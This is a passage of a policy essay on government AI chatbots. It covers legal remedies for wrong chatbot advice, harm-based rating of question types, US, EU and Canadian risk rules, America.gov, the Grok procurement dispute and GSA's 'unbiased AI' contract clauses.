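In English law, by contrast, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes central government liable for the wrongs of its servants and agents much as a private employer would be, with no exception for libel. The claimant does not have to prove that the statement is false or that anyone was careless, but the Defamation Act 2013 requires her to show that it caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. One father's private chat might not meet that test unless he acted on it or passed it on. A department would have several defences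 and could argue that a chatbot is neither a servant nor an agent. The better reply is probably that officials used the chatbot to publish the statement, but that argument would have to be tested in court. The manager would at least have a case to argue, which she would not have against the American federal government.

### Wrong advice from an airline and from a government

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but the airline's policy required people to apply before travelling. Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars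 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not hold that the chatbot had changed the contract. It found that the airline owed the customer reasonable care, gave him inaccurate information and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. The decision does not bind other courts, as a commentary on Mondaq cautions, but the tribunal reached it by applying existing law. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of the airline's website more than another. If the same law applied to a tax authority, one with correct guidance but an incorrect chatbot would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

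In the United States, the government mostly does not answer for wrong advice from its staff, and the leading case shows how harsh the result can be. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension. They told him the old limit and gave him an outdated form. He worked extra hours, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

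Richmond argued estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer a loss. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and Congress had not provided a pension for someone with his earnings. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had refused to spend. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it noted that it had reversed every such finding it had reviewed.

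This reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program gave the advice, so a chatbot's user should expect no better treatment than Richmond. The rule protects taxpayers and the legislature's authority, but it makes the person who tried to find out the law bear the whole loss from the mistake.

### Legitimate expectation and the ombudsman

British courts deal with official promises mainly through legitimate expectation, a doctrine that can stop a public body from unfairly going back on its word. In *Coughlan* (1999), the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in her home for life. Under an English tax case from 1989, a promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and a taxpayer who wants to rely on official advice about her own affairs must disclose all the relevant facts.

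These conditions are hard for a chatbot's users to meet. A parent who types "Can I get free childcare?" has disclosed almost nothing, and GOV.UK Chat's opening screens carry a warning about inaccuracy, which a court may well treat as a qualification. Even a clear answer could not oblige an authority to do something that statute forbids, so if the chatbot tells a couple earning £120,000 each that they qualify, no court will order the authority to give them the free hours. Legitimate expectation does not normally lead to damages, so a mother who took a job because of the answer would still have to pay the nursery.

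She could complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates whether poor administration by a government department has caused injustice. Complaining is free, and she would not have to prove a breach of law. The ombudsman may recommend an apology or compensation but cannot order either. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended payments to women whom the pensions department had been slow to tell about a higher pension age. That December, ministers apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

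### Automated legal guidance

In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), written before governments began using large language models, the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined this problem in tools such as the Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, which gives a taxpayer an answer after she responds to a series of questions. They argue that such tools present complicated law as if it were simple, a practice they call "simplexity". The answers can depart from the law in the taxpayer's favour or against her. A wealthy taxpayer can pay for an adviser who knows the exceptions and whose written opinion may protect her from penalties, but someone who relies on the free tool gets neither benefit.

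A language model makes this worse in one respect, because an agency can no longer publish every answer and check it in advance.

Blank and Osofsky also interviewed agency officials. According to Gizmodo's *Is AI Running the Government?*, they found that technical staff often built the chatbots in relative isolation, so it was not always clear how the tools should change when the agency's legal position changed. They recommended a clear chain of command and wanted chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human and that the answers are not legally binding.

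The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations based on this work in June 2022. It recommended that agencies correct errors promptly, keep a public record of changes to the guidance and make it easy to reach a person. Users should be able to get a dated written record of the conversation. An agency should also consider whether to protect people from penalties when they relied on the tool in good faith, and should tell them its decision prominently. If it reserves the right to depart from the tool's answers, it should disclose this within the tool. The recommendations are not binding, but the advice on records and penalties would help a misled user more than any of the court rulings above.

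### What a disclaimer achieves

In law, a disclaimer mainly affects whether a reader could reasonably rely on the answer. OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters because the one known reader had seen them and doubted the reply. Disclaimers have not yet helped Google against Starbuck. Adams left the issue for later because nobody had shown her which warning each user saw or how prominent it was. An operator that wants to rely on a warning should therefore keep a record of its wording, its position and the dates it appeared.

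In wrong-advice cases, a disclaimer's effect depends on the rest of the service. In the Mondaq commentary, a lawyer argues that a general warning counts for less when an organisation puts the chatbot in its official app, invites questions with serious consequences, answers without qualification and makes staff hard to reach. This opinion is not a ruling, but it fits the reasoning in *Moffatt*. English courts give effect to some disclaimers. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank avoided liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Later legislation lets judges disregard unfair notices of this kind.

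A disclaimer gives the least protection to people who never saw it. The nursery manager did not agree to any warning on the father's screen, and the father may repeat the accusation without it. The European accuracy rule has no exception for false data that carries a warning. A US federal agency hardly needs a disclaimer to avoid paying damages, since *Richmond* and the Tort Claims Act already protect it. There, the warning mainly informs users that they bear the risk. They ought to know this, but it doesn't reduce their loss.

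### A wrong deadline and a fine

Suppose a café owner asks a tax authority's chatbot when her return is due. The chatbot gives the date as 28 February, but the deadline is 31 January. She files on 20 February, and the authority fines her 100 pounds or dollars. The table shows who would probably bear the cost under each rule.

| Rule | Who bears the fine | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
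| *Moffatt*, if it applied to the state | The authority | Proof that it took reasonable care, or that she should have doubted the answer |
| US estoppel and tort law | The owner | Very little |
| US tax-penalty relief | Uncertain | Whether her reliance on the chatbot counts as a good enough reason |
| UK tax appeal | Probably the authority, which loses the fine | Whether the tribunal accepts a "reasonable excuse" and believes her account |
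| UK legitimate expectation | Probably the owner | A clear answer with no effective warning, and money for a court case |
| UK ombudsman | The authority, if it agrees | Its willingness to follow a recommendation |

American tax law shows how an older rule can fail to fit a chatbot. The Internal Revenue Service must cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by "an officer or employee", if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information. A chatbot's reply is in writing, but a program is neither an officer nor an employee. The owner might do better with the general rule that excuses late filing for "reasonable cause". *Richmond* does not settle her case, because she wants to avoid paying money rather than collect it from the Treasury. But after *Richmond*, a court is unlikely to apply estoppel.

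In Britain, her best option is the tax tribunal, which can cancel a penalty if she had a reasonable excuse and filed soon after she learned of her mistake. The court fees for a High Court claim based on legitimate expectation would be higher than the penalty. She also needs proof of what the chatbot told her. If she has cleared the conversation, as GOV.UK Chat sometimes advises, she may have no copy of it.

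The result can be much worse if she misses the deadline for claiming a benefit. An American agency may then have no power to pay her, and in *Richmond* the Supreme Court refused to use estoppel to create that power. German courts, by contrast, have developed a claim in social law that puts a wrongly advised person in the position she would have had with correct advice. An authority can therefore sometimes treat a late application as if it had arrived on time, but it cannot pay a benefit that the law does not provide.

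A user can lose out even if the chatbot says nothing false. If she types "I want to appeal against this fine" and gets a polite explanation of appeals, she may think she has lodged one. The commentary on Mondaq describes the same danger when bank customers try to dispute a payment. Whether her message counts as an appeal depends on the appeal rules, which an agency should settle before putting the chatbot online.

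### Whether weak remedies justify stronger checks

If people can seldom recover their losses afterwards, it seems governments should check more beforehand. I think this is largely right for two kinds of mistake.

No payment fully restores the nursery manager's reputation, and officials may be unable to repair a missed claim. But the authority that imposed a fine can usually cancel it. If it promised to waive penalties for anyone with a record of the wrong answer, it would undo most of the loss at little cost, and it could use the waiver requests to find where the chatbot was failing. That promise would also weaken the case for costly checks on every answer about a filing date.

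The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, as the argument also tends to assume. Liability may lead to compensation without preventing further errors. Starbuck alleges that Google's products kept making false claims after he notified the company. In the Munich case, PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search still returned much the same accusations after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

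Liability may also lead a government to say less. In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court warned that agencies liable for their advice would give less of it, and that people who cannot afford private advice would lose the most. This was a prediction, which the Court did not measure. Strict checks could have the same effect, and a business owner who gets no answer can miss a rule as easily as one who gets a wrong answer.

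Weak remedies give an agency no reason to carry out the checks. Immunity means the agency does not have to compensate citizens its chatbot misleads, so the pressure has to come from legislators, auditors or the agency's own management.

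## Deciding what the chatbot may answer and do

An agency's most important safety decision is whether it needs a chatbot at all and, if so, which questions the chatbot may answer. It makes this decision before writing content rules or building filters. An ordinary program often works better. For example, an online form for free childcare can ask for a parent's details, apply the eligibility conditions and give the same result every time. A language model is more useful when people don't know which form they need or describe their situation in words that no official page uses.

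The agency has to decide what the chatbot may answer and do for each type of question, rather than once for the whole service, because the same chatbot will get questions about opening hours and about deportation.

### Rating the questions

Staff can list the types of question people ask, using call-centre records, searches on the agency's website and past complaints. For each type, they rate the harm a wrong answer would do and consider whether anyone could undo it or would notice the mistake. A tax authority can cancel a fine, for example, but an immigration authority may have no power to accept a late application. Someone given the wrong opening hours will find out when they reach a closed office, but if the chatbot wrongly tells a parent that they don't qualify for childcare support, nobody may ever notice. Mistakes that nobody can undo or notice deserve a higher rating.

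The agency then gives each type one of four treatments:

- **Full answer:** the chatbot answers the user's particular question.
- **General information with a source:** the chatbot sets out the rules and links to the official page, but gives no verdict on the user's own case.
- **Human only:** the chatbot passes the user to a member of staff.
- **No service:** the chatbot tells the user that it doesn't deal with the subject. "Which party should I vote for?" belongs here.

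The table calculates expected harm for four types of question, using a chatbot that gets 100,000 questions a month. All the numbers are invented. One point of harm is a wasted trip to a closed office, and staff score every other mistake by how many wasted trips would be equally bad. Expected harm is the number of questions, times the share of bad answers, times the harm of each bad answer.

| Question type | Questions a month | Bad answers | Harm of each | Expected harm | Treatment |
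|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 60,000 | 2% | 1 | 1,200 | Full answer |
| Childcare eligibility | 30,000 | 10% | 50 | 150,000 | General information with a source |
| Visa deadline | 9,900 | 5% | 500 | 247,500 | Human only |
| User in danger | 100 | 5% | 100,000 | 500,000 | Human only, with emergency numbers shown at once |

Without restrictions, this chatbot would give 4,700 bad answers a month and have an accuracy of 95.3%. Only five of those bad answers would go to people in danger, but those five would account for 56% of the expected harm. Preventing all five would raise accuracy by just 0.005 percentage points, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would miss the improvement.

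The harm scores are value judgements, and the ranking depends on them. If staff scored a bad answer to someone in danger at 10,000 points instead of 100,000, that type would contribute 50,000 points, less than childcare or visas. The agency should therefore record who set each score and why, and check whether another defensible score would change the treatment. Here the lower score wouldn't change it, because each of these mistakes would still count as twenty times as harmful as a wrong visa deadline, and passing a hundred conversations a month to staff would take little of their time. Passing on the visa questions, at ten minutes each, would take 1,650 hours of staff time a month, or roughly a dozen full-time employees.

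"No service" is not a real option for users in danger, because they may write to the chatbot even if the agency has decided not to offer crisis support. For example, a man might write that he has lost his benefit and cannot go on. His message also looks like a question about benefits, so the treatment in the table only helps if the system recognises that he may be in danger.

### Which uses the law treats as high-risk

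In the United States, the White House budget office requires federal agencies to sort their uses of AI by risk. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The effect may be on civil rights, health, safety or access to critical government services, among other things. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

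Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact. For public services, these include uses that affect people's ability to apply for critical benefits, decide on their requests or determine whether they remain eligible. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also collect feedback from users and the public, and offer the people affected a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An independent reviewer within the agency must check the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that doesn't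 comply must stop using the AI.

There are exceptions. A chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, a condition that New York's two years of "beta" would have strained. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a misled user cannot enforce it. (A separate memorandum, M-26-04, deals with political neutrality.)

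The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The entries closest to government chatbots cover systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, to help examine visa and asylum applications, or to sort emergency calls. A provider may keep a listed system out of the high-risk category by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

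Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most Annex III systems. The assessment must identify who will be affected, how they might be harmed, and what the body will do if they are harmed, including how it will handle complaints.

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, gives public bodies more time to prepare for these duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 50 of the Act covers chatbots whatever their risk class. Since August 2026, its basic notice rule has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

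Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. A department fills in a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four levels. Like the ratings above, the levels depend partly on whether the effects are reversible and how long they last. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

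The next table shows how the three sets of rules would probably treat four tasks if they all applied to the same childcare benefit. These are interpretations of the texts, and no court has confirmed them.

| The chatbot's task | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the general conditions | Probably not high-impact | Not high-risk, but users must know it is AI | Outside |
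| Tells a parent that she qualifies | Unclear | Unclear | Probably outside, if no official relies on the answer |
| Submits her application | Probably high-impact, if the benefit is critical | Probably not high-risk, unless it also evaluates her | Probably outside, unless it also assesses her |
| Recommends a decision to a caseworker | High-impact, if the recommendation is a principal basis | High-risk, unless the task is merely preparatory | Covered |

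### Answers that no rule treats as decisions

All three sets of rules mainly cover official decisions. If a parent reads in a chatbot's answer that she earns too much, and so never applies, there is no official decision, but she may lose as much as if a caseworker had wrongly refused her.

A lawyer could argue that the American memorandum covers the parent's case, because its definition refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose, and her own decision not to apply affects her access to a service. But the agency would probably win that argument, because the list of presumed uses and a footnote both refer to an agency's decision or action. Vought later describes the risks of AI more broadly, including cases where AI "merely informs" a decision or "silently declines to take an action", which is close to what happens to the parent. However, that passage only explains how risks arise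 and does not extend the minimum practices to information tools.

European law similarly leaves open whether a chatbot evaluates a parent's eligibility when it asks for her age and income and replies "you qualify." It seems to, but an authority would say that it evaluates her only when she applies. Whether Annex III applies depends on a system's intended use, so the authority has a reason to describe the chatbot as a source of information, however users interpret its answers.

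There is a good case against applying the full set of duties to close this gap. People also act on search results, official web pages and leaflets, and nobody demands fundamental-rights assessments for leaflets. An agency facing months of paperwork before its chatbot could answer simple questions might not offer one. The White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). Even a modest reduction would be valuable. Vought partly accounts for this by requiring impact assessments to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it.

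The visa questions in the invented example show how restrictions can backfire. The chatbot gets 5% of the deadlines wrong. Suppose that staff would get 2% wrong, and that anyone who gives up before reaching them misses the deadline. Sending people to staff then reduces the harm only if fewer than about 3% give up. With a helpline as overloaded as the Canadian tax agency's, more than that would almost certainly give up. An agency in this position should hire more staff or let the chatbot give general information with a link to the official page.

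Unlike a leaflet, which someone can check once before publication, a language model writes a new text for each user. That justifies asking for testing, monitoring, a named owner and a way to report mistakes, even when a chatbot only informs. A formal appeal makes less sense because there is no decision to appeal against. It would also be sensible to vary these duties by type of question, so that a tool that gives office hours doesn't need the same documentation as one that gives visa deadlines.

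### Information or advice

The British government relies on a similar distinction for GOV.UK Chat. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the government has emphasised that the chatbot offers information about government services and not guidance. Dan Neidle, the founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, objected that it "gives the impression it provides advice". He asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare, a scheme that tops up what parents pay for care. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit".

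In fact, parents lose the benefit if they expect to earn more than £100,000. Neidle's invented salary would have come to exactly £100,000, so the chatbot's conclusion was arguably right, but its reason was false. A parent who believed that reason might accept a slightly larger rise and lose the benefit. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks for £1,300. The chatbot said his tax position depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this answer "stupid" because the tax doesn't apply to a MacBook.

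Ian Murray, the minister responsible, defended the chatbot as "much more accurate than the human context" and said it would free call-centre staff for other enquiries. The Canadian audit suggests he may be right about some helplines. But LBC quotes no British figures for human accuracy, and the comparison doesn't address Neidle's point about the kind of reply the chatbot gives.

An answer can be treated as advice if it applies a rule to the user's own facts. By this test, "You will still be eligible" is advice even if the notice on the opening screen calls it information, while "Parents who expect to earn more than £100,000 lose the benefit" is information because it only states the rule. The chatbot therefore gave Neidle advice by this test. If it had stated the limit and linked to the page, he could have worked out the answer himself.

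Drawing the line there leaves some people without the help they came for, because they couldn't apply the rule themselves and a list of conditions still requires them to. The clarifying questions that GDS added also make that limit harder to keep, since a reply that takes account of the user's circumstances is more helpful but comes closer to deciding whether they qualify. For childcare, the best compromise may be a chatbot that explains the conditions and then links to an ordinary eligibility form, which applies them reliably.

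### Estonia's chatbots without language models

Estonia's government chatbots used older language-processing software instead of large language models, according to a late-2025 BBC report quoted in Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*. The software breaks a request into small segments, picks out key words and infers what the user wants. The BBC judged such chatbots worse at handling the subtleties of human speech but "unlikely to give wrong or misleading answers".

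The argument for this design is strongest where staff write the replies. A lawyer can then approve each reply in advance, and two people who ask the same thing get the same text. But the software may still misunderstand the question and return a correct answer to a different question. A user who asks how to challenge a visa refusal might get the instructions for a new application, and nothing in the text would warn her. The BBC gave no error rate with its judgement. Canada's old Charlie also worked without a language model, and its mistakes show that avoiding generated text does not guarantee good answers.

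The American memorandum's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so the seven practices aren't required for a scripted chatbot. Such a chatbot can still misinform people, since a wrong deadline in its script would reach everyone who asks about it.

An agency can use a language model to interpret questions and answer the low-risk types, while showing fixed, approved text for visa deadlines and emergencies. This keeps the model's main advantage, its ability to handle ordinary language, and lets staff control the wording where a mistake would do the most harm.

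### From answers to transactions

The ratings need to be redone when a chatbot starts to act for people. Biometric Update reports that GDS is experimenting with ways to pass GOV.UK Chat's users to a department's own AI agent, an idea inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. A Ukrainian who asks Diia.AI for an income certificate receives it in an online account. This looks like a sensible first transaction, provided the chatbot only copies a record the state already holds. The user can check the certificate and ask for another if it's wrong. An application is riskier, because a mistake may make someone miss a deadline or lead an official to refuse the application.

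Sven Nyholm, who teaches AI ethics in Munich, told the BBC that chatbots cannot be accountable for what they do, so public administration requires human beings. This is a strong argument against letting a chatbot decide on applications, but a weaker one against letting it fill in a form if the user checks the form before submitting it and a named official is responsible for the service.

The United States plans to move quickly from answering questions to handling applications. America.gov, which launched on 29 September, draws on more than 29,000 official sources and takes questions about eligibility, fees and deadlines, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026). It therefore already answers some of the question types that score highly for harm. A reporter who tried it for Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), published on 7 October, got useful checklists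 and links, but the chatbot could not fill in a passport form or file a tax return. It also could not tell him for certain which states require a Social Security number to renew a driving licence.

The second phase depends on Login.gov, the federal sign-on service. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, Vought (2026) had already told agencies in August to adopt it for services that require signing in. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, Mary Bati, chief information officer of the National Design Studio, which built the site, describes people signing in once to use services such as Medicare and Social Security. Login.gov can verify the applicant's identity but can't show whether the chatbot understood her request.

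The executive order behind the site covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). The order excludes tax filing and services run by the military and intelligence agencies. Agencies must connect their forms to the site but keep control of their own records and legal responsibilities. The budget office has 90 days, until 28 December, to issue guidance on how to do this.

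Officials have given different dates for the first transactions. Bati expects online passport applications to start in December 2026 and to reach the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027. IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* reports that the White House promised passport renewals and Medicare enrolment this year, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that first-time applications would open next year. Blaze News quotes the site as promising forms, applications and renewals in 2027. A renewal service in December would be less of a change than it sounds, because people have been able to renew online for years, according to The Points Guy's *Applying for a passport is about to change*.

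Bati stresses that America.gov is a "doorway" and that the State Department will still decide who gets a passport. But the American memorandum lists systems through which people apply for a critical service as presumed high-impact uses. The agencies involved should therefore either carry out the seven practices or publish their reasons for thinking the presumption doesn't apply.

First-time applications need the most caution, because the new process removes a human check. At present, applicants must appear in person with proof of citizenship and identity and sign the form in front of an agent, who can catch some mistakes on the spot. Rubio promised "no appointment, no line, no middleman". The new system will also fill in information the government already holds. This saves typing, but an applicant may confirm an old error without reading it.

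The order keeps in-person, telephone and postal services open, so people who distrust the chatbot have an alternative. The State Department has scheduled eight special events for in-person passport applications in December and more in January, according to El Cronista's *Following a U.S. State Department directive, the United States will allow one-time* (2026).

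## Setting rules on offensive and political content

People who visit America.gov for a passport form can also ask its chatbot who won the 2020 election, and the answer carries the government's authority. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that the site runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People in the federal government had argued over Grok for more than a year before the site opened.

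### How Grok got into government

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, the social network Musk also owns. xAI apologised and blamed instructions its staff had added to the chatbot, not the underlying model. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. WIRED's sources believed that GSA had dropped an early deal with xAI because of what Grok wrote, but GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence from its offers was not "a final determination". The White House soon wanted Grok back on the list agencies buy from, according to an internal email reported by WIRED and summarised in Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*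 (2025) reports that on 25 September GSA announced that any agency could have Grok for 42 cents until March 2027, less than the dollar a year OpenAI charged for ChatGPT. GSA's safety team had reviewed Grok 4 and found it suitable, according to Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, has written repeatedly to the White House budget office asking it to bar Grok. More than 30 organisations signed the third letter in February 2026, according to the group's statement *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Public Citizen argues that the budget office's guidance requires agencies to stop using unsafe AI, and an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that the government is obliged to suspend Grok until it has completed a full review. The argument is strongest for high-impact uses, where the guidance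 does require an agency to stop if it can't comply, and weaker for uses such as drafting social media posts.

### Where the finding against Grok-4 comes from

Critics often quote a GSA report as finding that Grok-4 "does not meet the safety and alignment expectations" for general use by federal agencies. The quotation appears in The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Journal describes an internal report that a GSA team circulated to the agency's top officials, and quotes its warning of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Journal's article is the best source, and it is decent evidence that the report exists and is critical, but readers can't use it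 to check how GSA tested the model.

Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the list. His better-known reply, that the government's Grok is separate from the public one, was a private assurance to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Daily Kos' *Elon Musk's awful AI scores another win, courtesy of Donald Trump*, a partisan blog post retelling the Journal's story. GSA's head, Ed Forst, had raised concerns himself, and The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* reports that his warning reached the White House.

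The assurance has some merit, because if xAI's explanation of the July posts is right, a government version with different instructions would not have produced them. But a separate platform can still run the same model, and the GSA report was about how the model behaves without restraints. The government version's safety therefore depends on its restraints, which the assurance does not describe.

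"Unguarded configurations" may also explain why GSA's safety team approved Grok 4 in September but a later GSA report rejected it, since the two reviews may have used different set-ups. An agency choosing a model should therefore put the same questions to every candidate twice, once to the bare model to see what may reach users when a guardrail fails, and once with the system prompt, retrieval and guardrails it plans to use, to see what users will normally get.

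Few agencies seem to have wanted Grok, even at 42 cents. Reuters examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses and found that only three of the more than 400 entries naming a supplier involved Grok or xAI. OpenAI's models, including those inside Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234, Google's parent Alphabet for 33, and Anthropic's Claude, which the administration has since blacklisted, for 26. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, which has a $200 million deal with xAI, and many agencies left the supplier's name blank. Agencies also had the 42-cent price for only the last three months of 2025, which may explain part of the gap. Low use is weak evidence that offensive content put agencies off, because staff may have found other models better at the job. The public can still encounter Grok through America.gov, which now uses it.

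### The two principles

On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December to put the order into practice. It sets out the order's two principles for the language models that agencies buy.

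Truth-seeking means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

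An agency must request four things from every vendor: the policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. It may ask for more, and Vought suggests that chatbots for the public may need it. The extra disclosures can cover:

- training that affects factual accuracy, and any training done outside the United States;
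- the system prompts, particularly on how the model treats incomplete or disputed information;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
- changes made to satisfy a foreign government;
- the results of bias tests and how the vendor ran them;
- controls that a reseller has added to someone else's model.

One test for political bias uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask the chatbot to summarize one party's housing plan and then the other's, and compare the length, tone and any warnings. This measures part of neutrality, but the summaries should sometimes differ, for example when one plan contains a false figure.

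By 11 March 2026, agencies had to create a process for their own users, such as civil servants, to report violations. Vendors must also provide a reporting channel, but a general inbox is enough. The memorandum does not clearly give the same option to members of the public who get a one-sided answer from a government website. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

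The rules mainly target vendors. An agency can end a contract with a company that refuses to correct a biased model. But the agency or its contractor may write a public chatbot's system prompt, and if that prompt favours the governing party, the vendor has no similar power over the agency. The memorandum does not address this risk, although a government has more reason than most suppliers to want flattering answers about itself.

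### The contract terms and the word "unbiased"

GSA then tried to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow them, and listed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system.

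The March draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A fair argument for this is that a public body, not a software company, should decide what its chatbot refuses. But the supplier's policies may also stop the model from writing abusive text. An agency that switches them off would need to replace them with tested rules of its own.

In June GSA made one part of its proposed clause stricter. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance, not just make an effort, although GSA had removed the reference to diversity. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected. BSA, a trade group for software companies,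 asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones.

A coalition of civil-society groups went further and asked GSA to remove the principles. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition, argues that the terms are undefined and technically infeasible, and that secret benchmarks would let officials decide afterwards what counted as a violation. A developer that feared losing a contract might then adjust its model to please whoever was in power.

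This objection is serious, although vagueness alone does not make the principles unworkable. Civil services also require their staff to be "impartial" without defining the word for every case. This works because staff learn from guidance and past decisions, and can contest a finding against them. A supplier judged by a benchmark it has never seen has no such guidance, precedents or means of appeal. GSA could have answered much of the objection by publishing sample questions with good and bad answers and explaining its verdicts.

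The best argument for the principles is that a government should not endorse a model that produces false history or lectures people who ask about a passport. The administration's principles can also be used against models it likes. Public Citizen cited them in its campaign against Grok, which suggests that their meaning does not depend entirely on who is in office.

The final clause, which GSA issued in late September, drops most of the disputed language. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and prioritise accuracy, and that the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgements, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any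 material change that makes a model more biased, less restrained or less truthful. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, and the clause applies from 19 October.

Reactions were mostly relieved. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had belonged to the coalition, says that the shorter version leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation finds it hard to oppose testing for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. "Unsolicited" is easier to define. For example, praise for a minister in an answer about opening hours is unsolicited. A narrower test based on that word would catch real faults and give officials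 less discretion.

The clause also caps what a contractor pays after losing a contract for cause, at 25% of the affected order according to FedScoop. That is $250,000 on a one-million-dollar order but would be about ten cents on a 42-cent order, so the penalty is little deterrent while suppliers charge almost nothing for their models.

### America.gov's first two days

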